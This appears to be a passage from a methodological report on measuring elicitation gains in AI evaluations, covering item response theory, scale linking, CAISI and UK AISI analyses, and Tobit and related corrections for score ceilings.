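*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that few-shot prompting sometimes lowered the scores of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on medical tests. Few-shot prompting was part of Medprompt, a method designed to improve GPT-4's answers in specialised fields. But o1-preview was close to the maximum score on many of the tests, so a few questions could decide whether the effect was positive or negative. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 coding tasks. Structured prompts gave GPT-4o smaller gains than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some gains were negative.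 The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from two of the techniques, so the decline was not general. When researchers compare many prompts and models, some techniques with small benefits will appear to lower scores by chance, so evaluators should confirm any apparent reversal on new questions.

### Narrowing the possible curves

One might object that this is too sceptical, since a curve that removes one interaction may be absurd when applied to other results. The objection has some force if the evaluator tests several models at several levels of elicitation, because the same curve must then fit all the scores. These scores adapt an example from Loftus:

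| Model | Plain prompt | Better prompt | Better prompt and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Newest | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The gains in points look irregular. The better prompt adds 25, 5 and 20 points for the three models, and the tools add a further 5, 15 and 20. But if we replace the scores, from 10% up to 90%, with 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in order, every model gains 2 from the prompt and 1 from the tools.

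Now change the oldest model's score with tools from 40% to 55%. The models still keep the same order in every column, and each still improves from left to right, but no rescaling can make the gains equal. To see why, suppose that each rescaled score were the sum of a contribution from the model and a contribution from the level of elicitation. Two comparisons in the table would then give:

newest + better prompt > middle + tools (70% against 65%)

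middle + plain prompt > oldest + better prompt (45% against 35%)

Adding these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves:

newest + plain prompt > oldest + tools

But the newest model scores 50% with the plain prompt and the oldest now scores 55% with tools, which is a contradiction. This check is called double cancellation and comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of results is consistent with two factors adding together. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) describes how van Rijsbergen applied the theory to derive measures of how well search systems retrieve documents.

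A failed check shows that the gains differ on every scale, but it doesn't show that they shrink with each generation. In the altered table, either the newest model gained more from the better prompt than the middle one did, or the oldest gained more from the tools. Noise could also make some checks fail, since six models at four levels of elicitation allow 80 of them. The monotonic linear model is a statistical approach to the same problem. It assumes that the factors add together on a hidden scale, and that scores rise with that scale along a curve of any shape. Researchers can then test whether the remaining mismatch with the data is larger than noise would explain.

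Evaluators can also compare models with the same baseline score, a method psychologists call matching. Suppose an older large model and a newer small one both score 50% on a plain prompt, and a technique raises the older model to 65% and the newer one to 58%. The older model has gained more on any scale that preserves the order of scores, because both started at the same point. The evaluator needs enough questions to show that the baselines are close, and several pairs of models to separate the effect of a model's generation from that of its size. The comparison also assumes that the same curve relates ability to score for both models. If the older model is better at algebra and the newer one at geometry, equal scores don't mean equal ability, and a technique that helps only with algebra could affect them differently.

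### Decisions about the score itself

Some decisions, such as those that depend only on the number of successes, don't require any claim about hidden ability. Wagenmakers and colleagues object only to treating conclusions about observed scores as facts about an underlying process.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues give an example in which even an exact measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. In their imaginary 5 km race, training with a friend leads people to do one extra training run a week, whether they registered early or late. Late registrants finish 5 minutes faster as a result, but early registrants, who already train more, finish only 1 minute faster. An organiser who cares about finishing times can use those numbers directly, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that a friend motivates early registrants less, because both groups added the same amount of training.

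Assuming that a pattern of gains on one test will hold on another is a similar leap. In the earlier example, elicitation raised an older model's score from 20% to 40% and a newer model's from 80% to 92%. Suppose a harder test of the same skill lowers the log-odds of every score by 2, as a simple item response model would predict if every question were harder by that amount. The older model would then go from 3% to 8% and the newer one from 35% to 61%. The newer model gained fewer points than the older one on the original test but would gain about five times as many on the harder test.

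## Putting models and elicitation on one ability scale

The calculation in which a harder test reversed the comparison between the same two models used a simple item response model. Item response theory (IRT) puts ability and difficulty on one scale, so an evaluator can treat elicitation as a change in ability on that scale and check whether it is equally large for older and newer models. If the theory fits the results, the answer doesn't depend on the test's difficulty.

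### From right and wrong answers to an ability scale

The simplest version is the equation introduced with log-odds gain, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. It carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Solving it for the chance of success, and writing exp(x) for e to the power x, gives:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

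A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. At the same distances below the difficulty, the chance is 27%, 12% and 5%.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer program estimates them by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

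Fuller versions give each question up to three more numbers:

chance of success = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the question's discrimination, c is the chance of success by guessing, and d is the upper limit on the chance of success, even for a very able model. The upper limit is below 1 if, for example, the grading software sometimes rejects correct answers. The Rasch model sets a to 1, c to 0 and d to 1. If a is 2 instead, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 rather than 2.7.

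Evaluators have to decide how many of these numbers their data can support. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted several versions of the item response model to results from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination was wrong for all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark at most, and adding an upper limit improved it on none. But all eight benchmarks score written responses, where blind guessing is rare. For multiple-choice benchmarks, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) includes a guessing parameter.

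When discrimination is allowed to vary, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating question counts for more (*Position*, 2025). In practice the difference may be small. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) compared the Rasch model with a version that lets discrimination vary, using 473 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The version with varying discrimination fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

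### Elicitation as a shift in ability

Suppose a technique adds 1 unit to a model's ability. An older model has an ability of 0 and a newer one has an ability of 2. An evaluator gives both models an easy test and a hard test, and all questions within each test are equally difficult.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Gains in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −1) | 73% to 88% | 95% to 98% | 15 and 3 |
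| Hard (difficulty 3) | 5% to 12% | 27% to 50% | 7 and 23 |

Someone with only the easy test would report that elicitation helps the newer model one-fifth as much as the older one. On the hard test, it appears to help the newer model about three times as much as the older one. The technique has the same effect on ability in all four cases.

Elicitation adds the most points, about 24, when it moves a model from half a unit below the difficulty of the questions to half a unit above it. That happens at a difficulty of 0.5 for the older model and 2.5 for the newer one. At 1.5, halfway between, both gain about 20 points. The technique looks better on the older model if the test is easier than that, and on the newer model if it is harder.

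Switching to relative or normalised gain doesn't solve the problem. The older model has the larger relative gain on both tests (1.21 against 1.03, and 2.5 against 1.9), while the newer model has the larger normalised gain on both (62% against 56%, and 32% against 8%). If a technique adds the same amount to two models' abilities, this pattern will hold at every test difficulty. An evaluator who always used relative gain would conclude that elicitation was becoming less effective as models improved, and one who always used normalised gain would conclude the opposite. Only the odds ratio, which is 2.7 in all four cases, shows that the technique has the same effect on both models.

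To test whether the effect really changes from one generation to the next, the evaluator can add it to the equation:

log-odds of success = ability + E × (δ + γ × G) − difficulty

E is 1 for results with elicitation and 0 for baseline results. G counts generations, starting from 0 for the oldest. The effect of elicitation is δ for the oldest models and changes by γ with each generation, so γ is the interaction between elicitation and generation. If δ is 1 and γ is −0.3, the technique adds 1 unit of ability to the oldest generation, 0.7 to the next and 0.4 to the one after. If newer models need less elicitation, γ is negative. Testing this requires baseline and elicited results for every model, and several models in each generation, since models of the same age also differ in how much they gain.

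Psychologists worked on the same problem with people. In the 1970s Gerhard Fischer extended the Rasch model to measure the effects of treatments and training. In one of his versions, a person can have a different ability for each question, but the treatment adds the same amount to all of them. For one model tested twice on the same questions, this leads to a very simple estimate:

δ = ln(questions newly solved ÷ questions newly failed)

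If the chance of solving a question rises from p to q, the chance of failing first and then succeeding is (1 − p) × q, and the chance of the reverse is p × (1 − q). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, which is the same for every question if the effect on log-odds is the same. The formula therefore works without using questions that had the same outcome both times.

The newer model in the earlier reporting example went from 80% to 92% on 200 questions, newly solving 30 and newly failing 6. Its δ is ln(30 ÷ 6), or about 1.6. The log-odds gain from its total scores is only about 1.1, because averaging over easy and hard questions shrinks the estimate. Suppose the older model, which went from 20% to 40%, newly solved 50 questions and newly failed 10. Its δ is also about 1.6, so the technique helped both models equally on this scale, although their gains were 12 and 20 points.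 These estimates are rough because few answers changed, with standard errors of about 0.45 for the newer model and 0.35 for the older one.

Susan Embretson's 1991 model of learning and change instead lets each person gain a different amount. It treats the improvement as a second ability, separate from the person's initial ability. An evaluator who adapted this to AI would estimate a separate δ for each model and could plot these estimates against release dates, without assuming that the effect changes by equal steps.

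### Linking an old test to a harder one

IRT can also put two tests on one scale, which *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) considered a particular advantage for AI because systems develop so fast. Suppose an evaluator gave an old test to older models and a harder one to newer models, with 20 questions appearing in both. The evaluator fits a Rasch model to each test separately, setting the average difficulty of each to zero. The shared questions are among the hardest in the old test, with an average difficulty of 1.4, and among the easiest in the new one, with an average of −0.9. Since they are the same questions, the zero point of the new scale must be 2.3 units higher than that of the old one. A newer model with an ability of 0.2 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 2.5 on the old scale.

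This correction doesn't affect elicitation gains, because adding 2.3 to both the baseline and the elicited ability leaves the difference unchanged. But when discrimination varies between questions, the two fits may also use units of different sizes. If the difficulties of the shared questions have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the old scale and 1.0 on the new one, a gain of 1 unit on the new scale equals a gain of 0.8 units on the old one.

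The evaluator should also compare the shared questions one by one. If most have moved by about 2.3 units and one has moved by 4.5, something other than the change of scale has made that question easier. For example, the newer models may have seen it in training. The evaluator should leave that question out of the link.

Shared models can link benchmarks, just as shared questions can. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) combined results from four coding benchmarks. Few agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, appeared on more than one leaderboard, but individual models and scaffolds overlapped much more often. The researchers therefore estimated a separate ability for each model and each scaffold, and used these to connect the benchmarks.

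Estimates on a linked scale depend on the data used to fit it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) warns that all the estimates may change if the set of test-takers or questions changes. Evaluators who add a new generation of models should therefore refit the whole scale and recalculate the older gains, rather than compare new estimates with those in an earlier report.

### How government institutes use these models

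The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in May. It fitted a Rasch model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields, such as cybersecurity and mathematics. On its scale, 200 points correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, so one unit of Rasch ability equals about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, with margins of error just under 30 points. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

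GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The three mathematics benchmarks hardly show this difference, since DeepSeek V4 scored 96–97% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On CAISI's hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A common scale can separate the models because it also uses results from the harder benchmarks.

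CAISI ran every model in the same kind of scaffold with fixed token budgets, so its published scores compare models and don't measure elicitation. The same method could measure elicitation if an evaluator scored a model again in a second scaffold, as a separate entry. The difference between the two scores would be the elicitation gain, and a gain of 100 points would multiply the odds of success by about 1.8.

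CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) shows how an institute can maintain such a scale as tests age. CAISI kept results from older benchmarks, including Cybench, in the calculation while reporting new scores mainly on harder ones. It also fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity, which showed a difference that a single overall scale would have hidden. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 overall, but in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2.

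A report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, recommends a broader family of methods (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of the same kind, and estimates the second with generalised linear mixed models. These are regressions for outcomes such as right or wrong answers, in which some terms, such as the difficulty of each question, are treated as random draws from a larger population. The Rasch model is one of these if the evaluator treats its question difficulties this way.

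The distinction affects what an evaluator can claim about a technique. A prompt might clearly raise the score on a test's 100 questions while the evidence that it would help on 100 new ones remains weak. Keller and colleagues tried their method on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. Mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

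They also separated variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, a distinction that an average score hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent across attempts on the penguin questions, where more of the variation lay between questions. They more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question on the fallacies. A majority vote over several attempts can change the result only where the answers vary, so it can change more results on the fallacies.

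The UK AI Security Institute has applied mixed models to elicitation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten attempts at each task. They tested OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high. They estimated how much each step up in effort added to the log-odds of success, separately for each of these two models and for easy, medium and hard tasks. The effect was positive for o3-mini at every difficulty. For o1 it was positive on easy and medium tasks, but on hard tasks the estimate was compatible with zero.

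Most tasks gave little information, because the models either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. The researchers found that an analysis fitted better when it let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, in addition to the effects of model, difficulty and effort. Without this, an analysis overstates how much ten identical results on one task show about other tasks.

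### Do scaffolds add the same amount to every model?

Public leaderboards for coding agents provide much larger data sets, though nobody designed them as experiments. Ge and colleagues assumed that an agent's ability is the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability, so that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model. They tested this assumption by predicting results for combinations of models and scaffolds that they had left out of the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions scored 0.930 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.949 of a fit to all the results. This is a weak test of whether the abilities add, because predictions based only on how often agents solved each task scored 0.852.

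Bulut tested the assumption by adding a term for each pair of model and scaffold. The data came from 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. On both benchmarks, the pair term significantly improved the fit, so scaffolds do not add exactly the same amount to every model. But the pair effects were fairly small. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 8% and pairs for 4%. Among the 35 SWE-bench runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

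Some pairs departed much further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 53%, with an agent built by the company EPAM. With the same agent, GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks, compared with 38–39% in two other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues expect such cases to become more common, because developers increasingly train models together with specialised scaffolds.

The pair term covers anything peculiar to a combination of model and scaffold, including differences between versions of the same scaffold and chance variation between runs. It would also absorb any steady decline in the usefulness of scaffolds across model generations, so it doesn't show whether such a decline is happening. Detecting one would require a term for the model's release date, like γ above. Even a clear trend might not be causal, because teams choose which models and scaffolds to submit together.

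Bulut's results offer some support for adding effects in log-odds rather than percentages. For 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had appeared separately but not together, the IRT predictions were wrong by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for a rule that added percentages. But that rule added the average score of all runs with the same model to the average of all runs with the same scaffold, then subtracted the overall average. If a strong model averages 75%, its scaffold also averages 75% because teams use it only with strong models, and the overall average is 53%, the rule predicts 97% because it counts the strength of the models twice. A fairer comparison would have estimated the two effects jointly in percentages, as the IRT model did in log-odds. Using the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't improve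 these predictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the scaffold helped slightly, reducing the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

### Perfect scores and the choice of prior

A perfect score gives no finite estimate of a model's ability, just as it has no finite log-odds. Similarly, a question that every model fails has no finite difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all models had the same result. For a model with a perfect score, the usual solution is to use a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities are plausible, made before seeing the results.

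The prior can then determine the size of the gain. Suppose that elicitation raises a model's score from 18 to 20 on a test of 20 questions, all with a difficulty of 0. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability rises from about 1.5 to 2.1, a gain of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 3, the same answers raise it from about 2.1 to 3.8, a gain of 1.75, which is almost three times as large. When a score is perfect or nearly perfect, an evaluator who reports a gain should repeat the calculation with a wider and a narrower prior. If the result changes this much, the test contains too little information to measure the gain.

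A prior can also produce an estimate where there are no relevant data. Luettgau and colleagues list effects of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, although they tested both models only without reasoning. These effects are indistinguishable from zero, as they expected, but they reflect the prior and are not evidence of whether reasoning would help those models.

### Elicitation that doesn't act on ability

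The equations above assume that a technique helps equally, in log-odds, with every question. The search tool mentioned under adaptive testing would break this assumption because it helps mainly with factual questions. If the older model's test is mostly factual and the newer model's is mostly reasoning, the tool will seem to have lost its effect. Linking the tests won't correct this, because a link adjusts for how hard the questions are, not for what they require. The evaluator needs to estimate a separate effect for each type of question, and needs enough questions of each type to do so.

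A single ability sometimes fails to describe models well, even before elicitation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe models' results on safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The three factors explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single factor explained 47% and fitted poorly. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Fine-tuning that removes refusals would therefore raise some benchmark scores and lower others, so a single number could not describe the change.

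Other techniques repair faults unrelated to difficulty, such as the spurious failures that METR describes. Suppose a grading program fails to read 20% of correct answers. Two models that would otherwise score 30% and 90% get 24% and 72%. A prompt that specifies the answer format fixes the problem, and the models gain 6 and 18 points. Both scores rise by a factor of 1.25, so relative gain correctly shows that the fix was equally effective for both models. The log-odds gains are 0.3 and 1.25, which would suggest that the prompt improved the stronger model's ability four times as much as the weaker model's. In IRT terms, the prompt raised the upper limit d from 80% to 100% without changing ability.

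Something similar may have affected GLM-5.2. CAISI used the developer's prompt for formatting answers to mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three benchmarks. If a prompt raises a score from 92% to 97% by improving a model's ability, the gain is about 180 points on CAISI's scale, nearly the difference between DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If it only makes correct answers readable, the gain in ability is zero. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading a sample of the failed answers, because a statistical model can't distinguish between them.

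An evaluator can also quickly check whether one scale suits the data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* ranks models by their overall success and then counts how often a weaker model outperforms a stronger one on a particular question, though some of these reversals happen by chance. For elicitation, the evaluator can compare a model's results with and without the technique. If the model fails many questions with the technique that it reliably solves without it, a uniform rise in ability describes the change poorly.

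### Few models and many questions

AI evaluators often have fewer than 100 models and thousands of questions, whereas psychologists usually have thousands of people answering a few dozen questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the standard methods work in the AI setting. The study simulated results using realistic question difficulties and model abilities from six benchmarks, then checked whether four estimation methods could recover those values. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods were sometimes too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods that were fast enough sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question estimates, especially when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

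Both problems are likely in a study of elicitation across generations. Models from the same developer and year tend to cluster, and an evaluator may have access to only ten or twenty models. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to estimate the properties of questions well. CAISI had only 35, although the Rasch model makes estimation easier because it estimates just one number per question.

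Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed how unstable the estimates can be, even with many more models. They randomly split their models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An evaluator who picked questions this way without priors would get a test much less sensitive than it looked.

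Bulut also followed Jiang and colleagues' recommendation to simulate data similar to one's own and check whether the method recovers the right answer. The simulated leaderboards had 15 models and 6 scaffolds. When the performance of model-scaffold pairs differed only slightly from a simple sum of model and scaffold effects, predictions for untested pairs were off by about 5 percentage points. When it differed a lot, the error was 14 to 15 points. Adding tasks reduced that error only a little, and testing more of the possible pairs helped more. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore test more models both with and without elicitation before adding tasks.

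Errors in the records can matter as much as the method. Two of the SWE-bench runs that Bulut downloaded had broken files. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its detailed results marked every task as unsolved. Including these two runs would have increased the estimated variation between pairs more than fivefold, because IRT treats a score of zero as extremely low ability. Comparing the detailed results with the reported totals was enough to find them.

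### Equal steps are an assumption

Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that the older and newer models in the two-test example improved by the same amount. The Rasch model has an equivalent form that uses ratios:

chance of success = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the exponential of ability and D is the exponential of difficulty. This form makes the same predictions for every model and question. But the older model's A rises from 1 to 2.7 and the newer model's from 7.4 to 20.1, so the gains are 1.7 and 12.7, whereas on the ability scale both are 1. No test result could distinguish the two forms, so the equal spacing of the ability scale is a convention, and the limits on any order-preserving scale described in the previous section apply to it.

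The evaluator can test whether a technique multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on different questions and for different models. AI is well suited to this test because an evaluator can run a model on the same question many times to measure its chance of success, while a person would remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that observable probabilities make the cancellation conditions of conjoint measurement testable in AI evaluation. It also lists as a caveat that the curve relating ability to probability can be chosen freely.

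A simple version of the test is to split the questions into easy and hard halves, using difficulties estimated from other models, and calculate δ for each. If a technique multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in both halves and for both generations, the evaluator has good reason to expect a similar factor on a new test of the same skill. If it multiplies them by 2.7 on easy questions and 1.2 on hard ones, a single figure for the gain would mislead anyone using it to predict performance on harder tasks.

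## Scores cut off at the limit and noise in gain scores

Item response models suit questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Many AI tests instead give partial credit, such as a mark out of 10 for a research plan, or measure how many tokens or minutes a model needs, up to a fixed limit. Results from these tests often cluster at the limit. Full marks are then a censored score, because the work may have barely earned them or been much better than they required.

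### The Tobit model

The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin published in 1958, is a method for such data. It assumes that each score reflects an underlying performance that has no upper limit and follows a bell curve. In the model, the test records this performance exactly if it is below the cap and otherwise records the cap.

A computer program then searches for the mean and standard deviation that make the recorded scores most likely. For a score below the cap, it uses the height of the bell curve at that score. For a score at the cap, it uses the area under the curve from the cap upwards, which is the chance of a performance at or above the cap.

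Suppose a grader marks a model's work on many tasks as a fraction of full marks. The underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and elicitation raises their mean from 0.9 to 1.1, but the grader can't award more than 1.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying mean | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of scores at the cap | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| Recorded mean | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

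The recorded means come from this formula:

recorded mean = μ × Φ(z) − σ × φ(z) + c × (1 − Φ(z))

μ and σ are the underlying mean and standard deviation, c is the cap, and z is (c − μ)/σ. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The recorded gain is half the true gain.

The scores below the cap are enough to recover the rest of the distribution. After elicitation, 31% of scores are below 1 and 16% are below 0.9. On any bell curve, the 31% point is half a standard deviation below the mean and the 16% point is one standard deviation below. The 0.1 between them is therefore half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 0.2 and the mean is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The same reasoning gives a mean of 0.9 for the baseline. The Tobit model does this with all the scores at once.

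The result is a gain in underlying performance. The documentation for *QuantileMix* (2026), a statistics package that includes a Tobit model, warns that the estimate is not a change in the average recorded score. An evaluator who reports 0.20 should add that the average recorded score rose by 0.10.

### How the correction can invent a gain

The calculation depends on the shape of the curve above the cap, where there are no data. With a bell curve, the performances recorded as full marks average 1.13 before elicitation and 1.20 afterwards. If they averaged 1.05 both times, the true gain would be 0.12, and if they averaged 1.5, it would be 0.29. The recorded scores would be identical in all three cases, so a good fit to them can't show which gain is right.

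Sometimes full marks are the best possible performance. If a grader checks whether a plan contains ten required steps, no plan can do better than include all ten. The gain is then 0.10, and the Tobit model doubles it. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, distinguish the kind of cap used in the Tobit model from an "essential maximum", which, like the speed of light, can be approached but not passed. Scores with an essential maximum flatten gradually as they approach it, instead of being cut off.

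Comparing pieces of work that all earned full marks can show whether a surplus exists. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a judge to compare pairs of transcripts on questions that strong models all solved. The comparisons improved predictions of the models' capability, but they helped less when the researchers kept only questions that more of the models had solved. This drop in benefit was largest in science, where transcripts were often short, and smallest in agent tasks, where models can reach the same solution in very different ways.

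### Evidence from simulations and real tests

*Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) simulated 200 people taking a test five times, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The underlying scores rose by 5 points on average. When the cap was so low that 43% of people had reached it by the last test, an ordinary analysis estimated the rise at 4.16 points and the Tobit model estimated it at 5.00. With 18% at the cap, the ordinary estimate was 4.75.

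The cap also created a false correlation between people's starting scores and their gains. The two were unrelated in the simulation, but at the lowest cap the ordinary analysis found a correlation of −0.60, while the Tobit model estimated 0.03. An evaluator who used the ordinary analysis on data like these would conclude that elicitation helps stronger models less. Deleting everyone who reached the cap, or treating their capped scores as missing, still gave biased results. However, the simulation favored the Tobit model, because the researchers drew the underlying scores from the normal distribution that it assumes.

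They then analysed a real memory test, in which 608 adults tried four times to recall the same 12 words. By the fourth attempt, 44% of the youngest group had recalled all 12, compared with 16% of the oldest.

| Age group | Average gain, ordinary analysis | Average gain, Tobit model |
|---|---|---|
| 19–39 | 3.57 words | 4.30 words |
| 40–59 | 3.87 words | 4.25 words |
| 60–97 | 3.81 words | 3.96 words |

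The youngest group moved from the smallest gain to the largest. A hidden surplus makes sense here, since someone who recalls 12 words might have recalled 14 from a longer list. But the youngest and oldest groups' gains differ by less than 1.5 standard errors in either analysis, so the data don't firmly establish either ranking.

Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, were more reassuring about ordinary methods. They imposed artificial caps on real test scores used in "value-added" measures, which judge teachers by their students' results. According to Šimkovic and Träuble's review, the Tobit model improved the estimates considerably, but the ordinary method did reasonably well until the cap affected more than half of the scores. A softer ceiling, which compressed high scores instead of cutting them off, did somewhat less damage. Wang and colleagues advise caution once 20% of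 people reach the cap on any occasion, especially when that share differs between groups. It usually does differ between older and newer AI models.

A cap also does more harm when one set of scores is more spread out than the other. Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, ran 1,000 simulations for each of many settings. The results below are for two groups of 200 people, with 20% of the first group at the cap. In the first and last columns of figures, the second group's standard deviation is 1.5 times as large as the first's. The errors are in estimates of Cohen's d, whose true value is 0.5.

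| Method | False positives, unequal spread | Error in d, equal spread | Error in d, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat capped scores as exact | 33% | −6% | −44% |
| Delete capped scores | 93% | −28% | −118% |
| Tobit model | 11% | −2% | −24% |
| Liu and Wang's correction | 3% | +2% | +4% |

The false-positive rate should be 5%, but it is higher for the first three methods because the cap removes more from the high scores of the more varied group, which lowers that group's average even when the underlying means are equal. The standard Tobit model assumes that both groups have equal spread, whereas Liu and Wang's correction estimates each group's mean and standard deviation separately, much like the calculation by hand above. An elicitation technique that helps with some tasks and hurts with others will increase the spread, so evaluators should expect this problem. Both corrections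 performed poorly when the underlying scores had a long tail of high values.

The errors in the equal-spread column are small because a cap shrinks both the difference between means and the standard deviation, and d is the first divided by the second. The cap can still do harm there. In the worked example, the recorded gain is half the true gain, but d falls only from 1.0 to 0.83.

Šimkovic and Träuble simulated scores that flatten towards a limit, repeating each setting 10,000 times. For simulated ratings, the measured difference between two groups shrank towards zero near either end of the scale, and its confidence interval narrowed. Tests designed to show that a difference is negligible then indicated that the groups were equal, although their underlying levels still differed. An evaluator could make the same mistake near a ceiling. If the whole confidence interval for a gain lies below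 an agreed threshold, the scores barely changed, but the underlying capability may have changed more.

No method in their study was best in every case. Converting scores to logarithms or log-odds before testing worked well for continuous scores if the conversion matched the way the scores flattened. For counts of successes out of a fixed total, rank-based tests detected real differences up to 25 percentage points more often than tests on log-odds. Discarding the most extreme scores worked worst for these counts, detecting real differences up to 50 percentage points less often than the rank-based tests.

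Simulation can also help settle whether a ceiling explains a missing effect. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A later team found no such difference, and Schnall blamed a ceiling, since many participants in the later study had chosen the harshest rating. According to Šimkovic and Träuble, one critic fitted a Tobit model and still found no significant effect. Another simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and calculated that the later study would have had a 70–84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Evaluators who attribute a small elicitation gain to a ceiling can run the same kind of simulation.

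Researchers who use a Tobit model should publish its estimate next to the ordinary one. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, did this for attitudes rated on fixed scales. In its second study, the scenarios increased the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The first study showed no sign that a ceiling had hidden an effect.

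### Other models for graded scores and budgets

Beta regression suits fractional marks that approach their limits gradually. It models the log-odds of the average mark and lets the spread shrink near 0 and 1. It can't handle marks of exactly 0 or 1, so an evaluator has to model those separately. When the mark is a count, such as 14 of 18 required steps, a related method, beta-binomial regression, allows for full marks.

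Ordinal regression suits grades such as 1 to 5. It assumes an underlying scale with four cut-off points between the grades and estimates their positions from the data, so the step from 4 to 5 can be larger than the step from 1 to 2. The top grade covers everything above the last cut-off, much as the cap does in the Tobit model. If nearly all the work earns a 5, the estimate again depends mostly on the assumed curve.

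Survival analysis is the usual tool for time and token budgets. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Similarly, if a run reaches a limit of 10 million tokens without finishing, we know only that the model needed more than 10 million.

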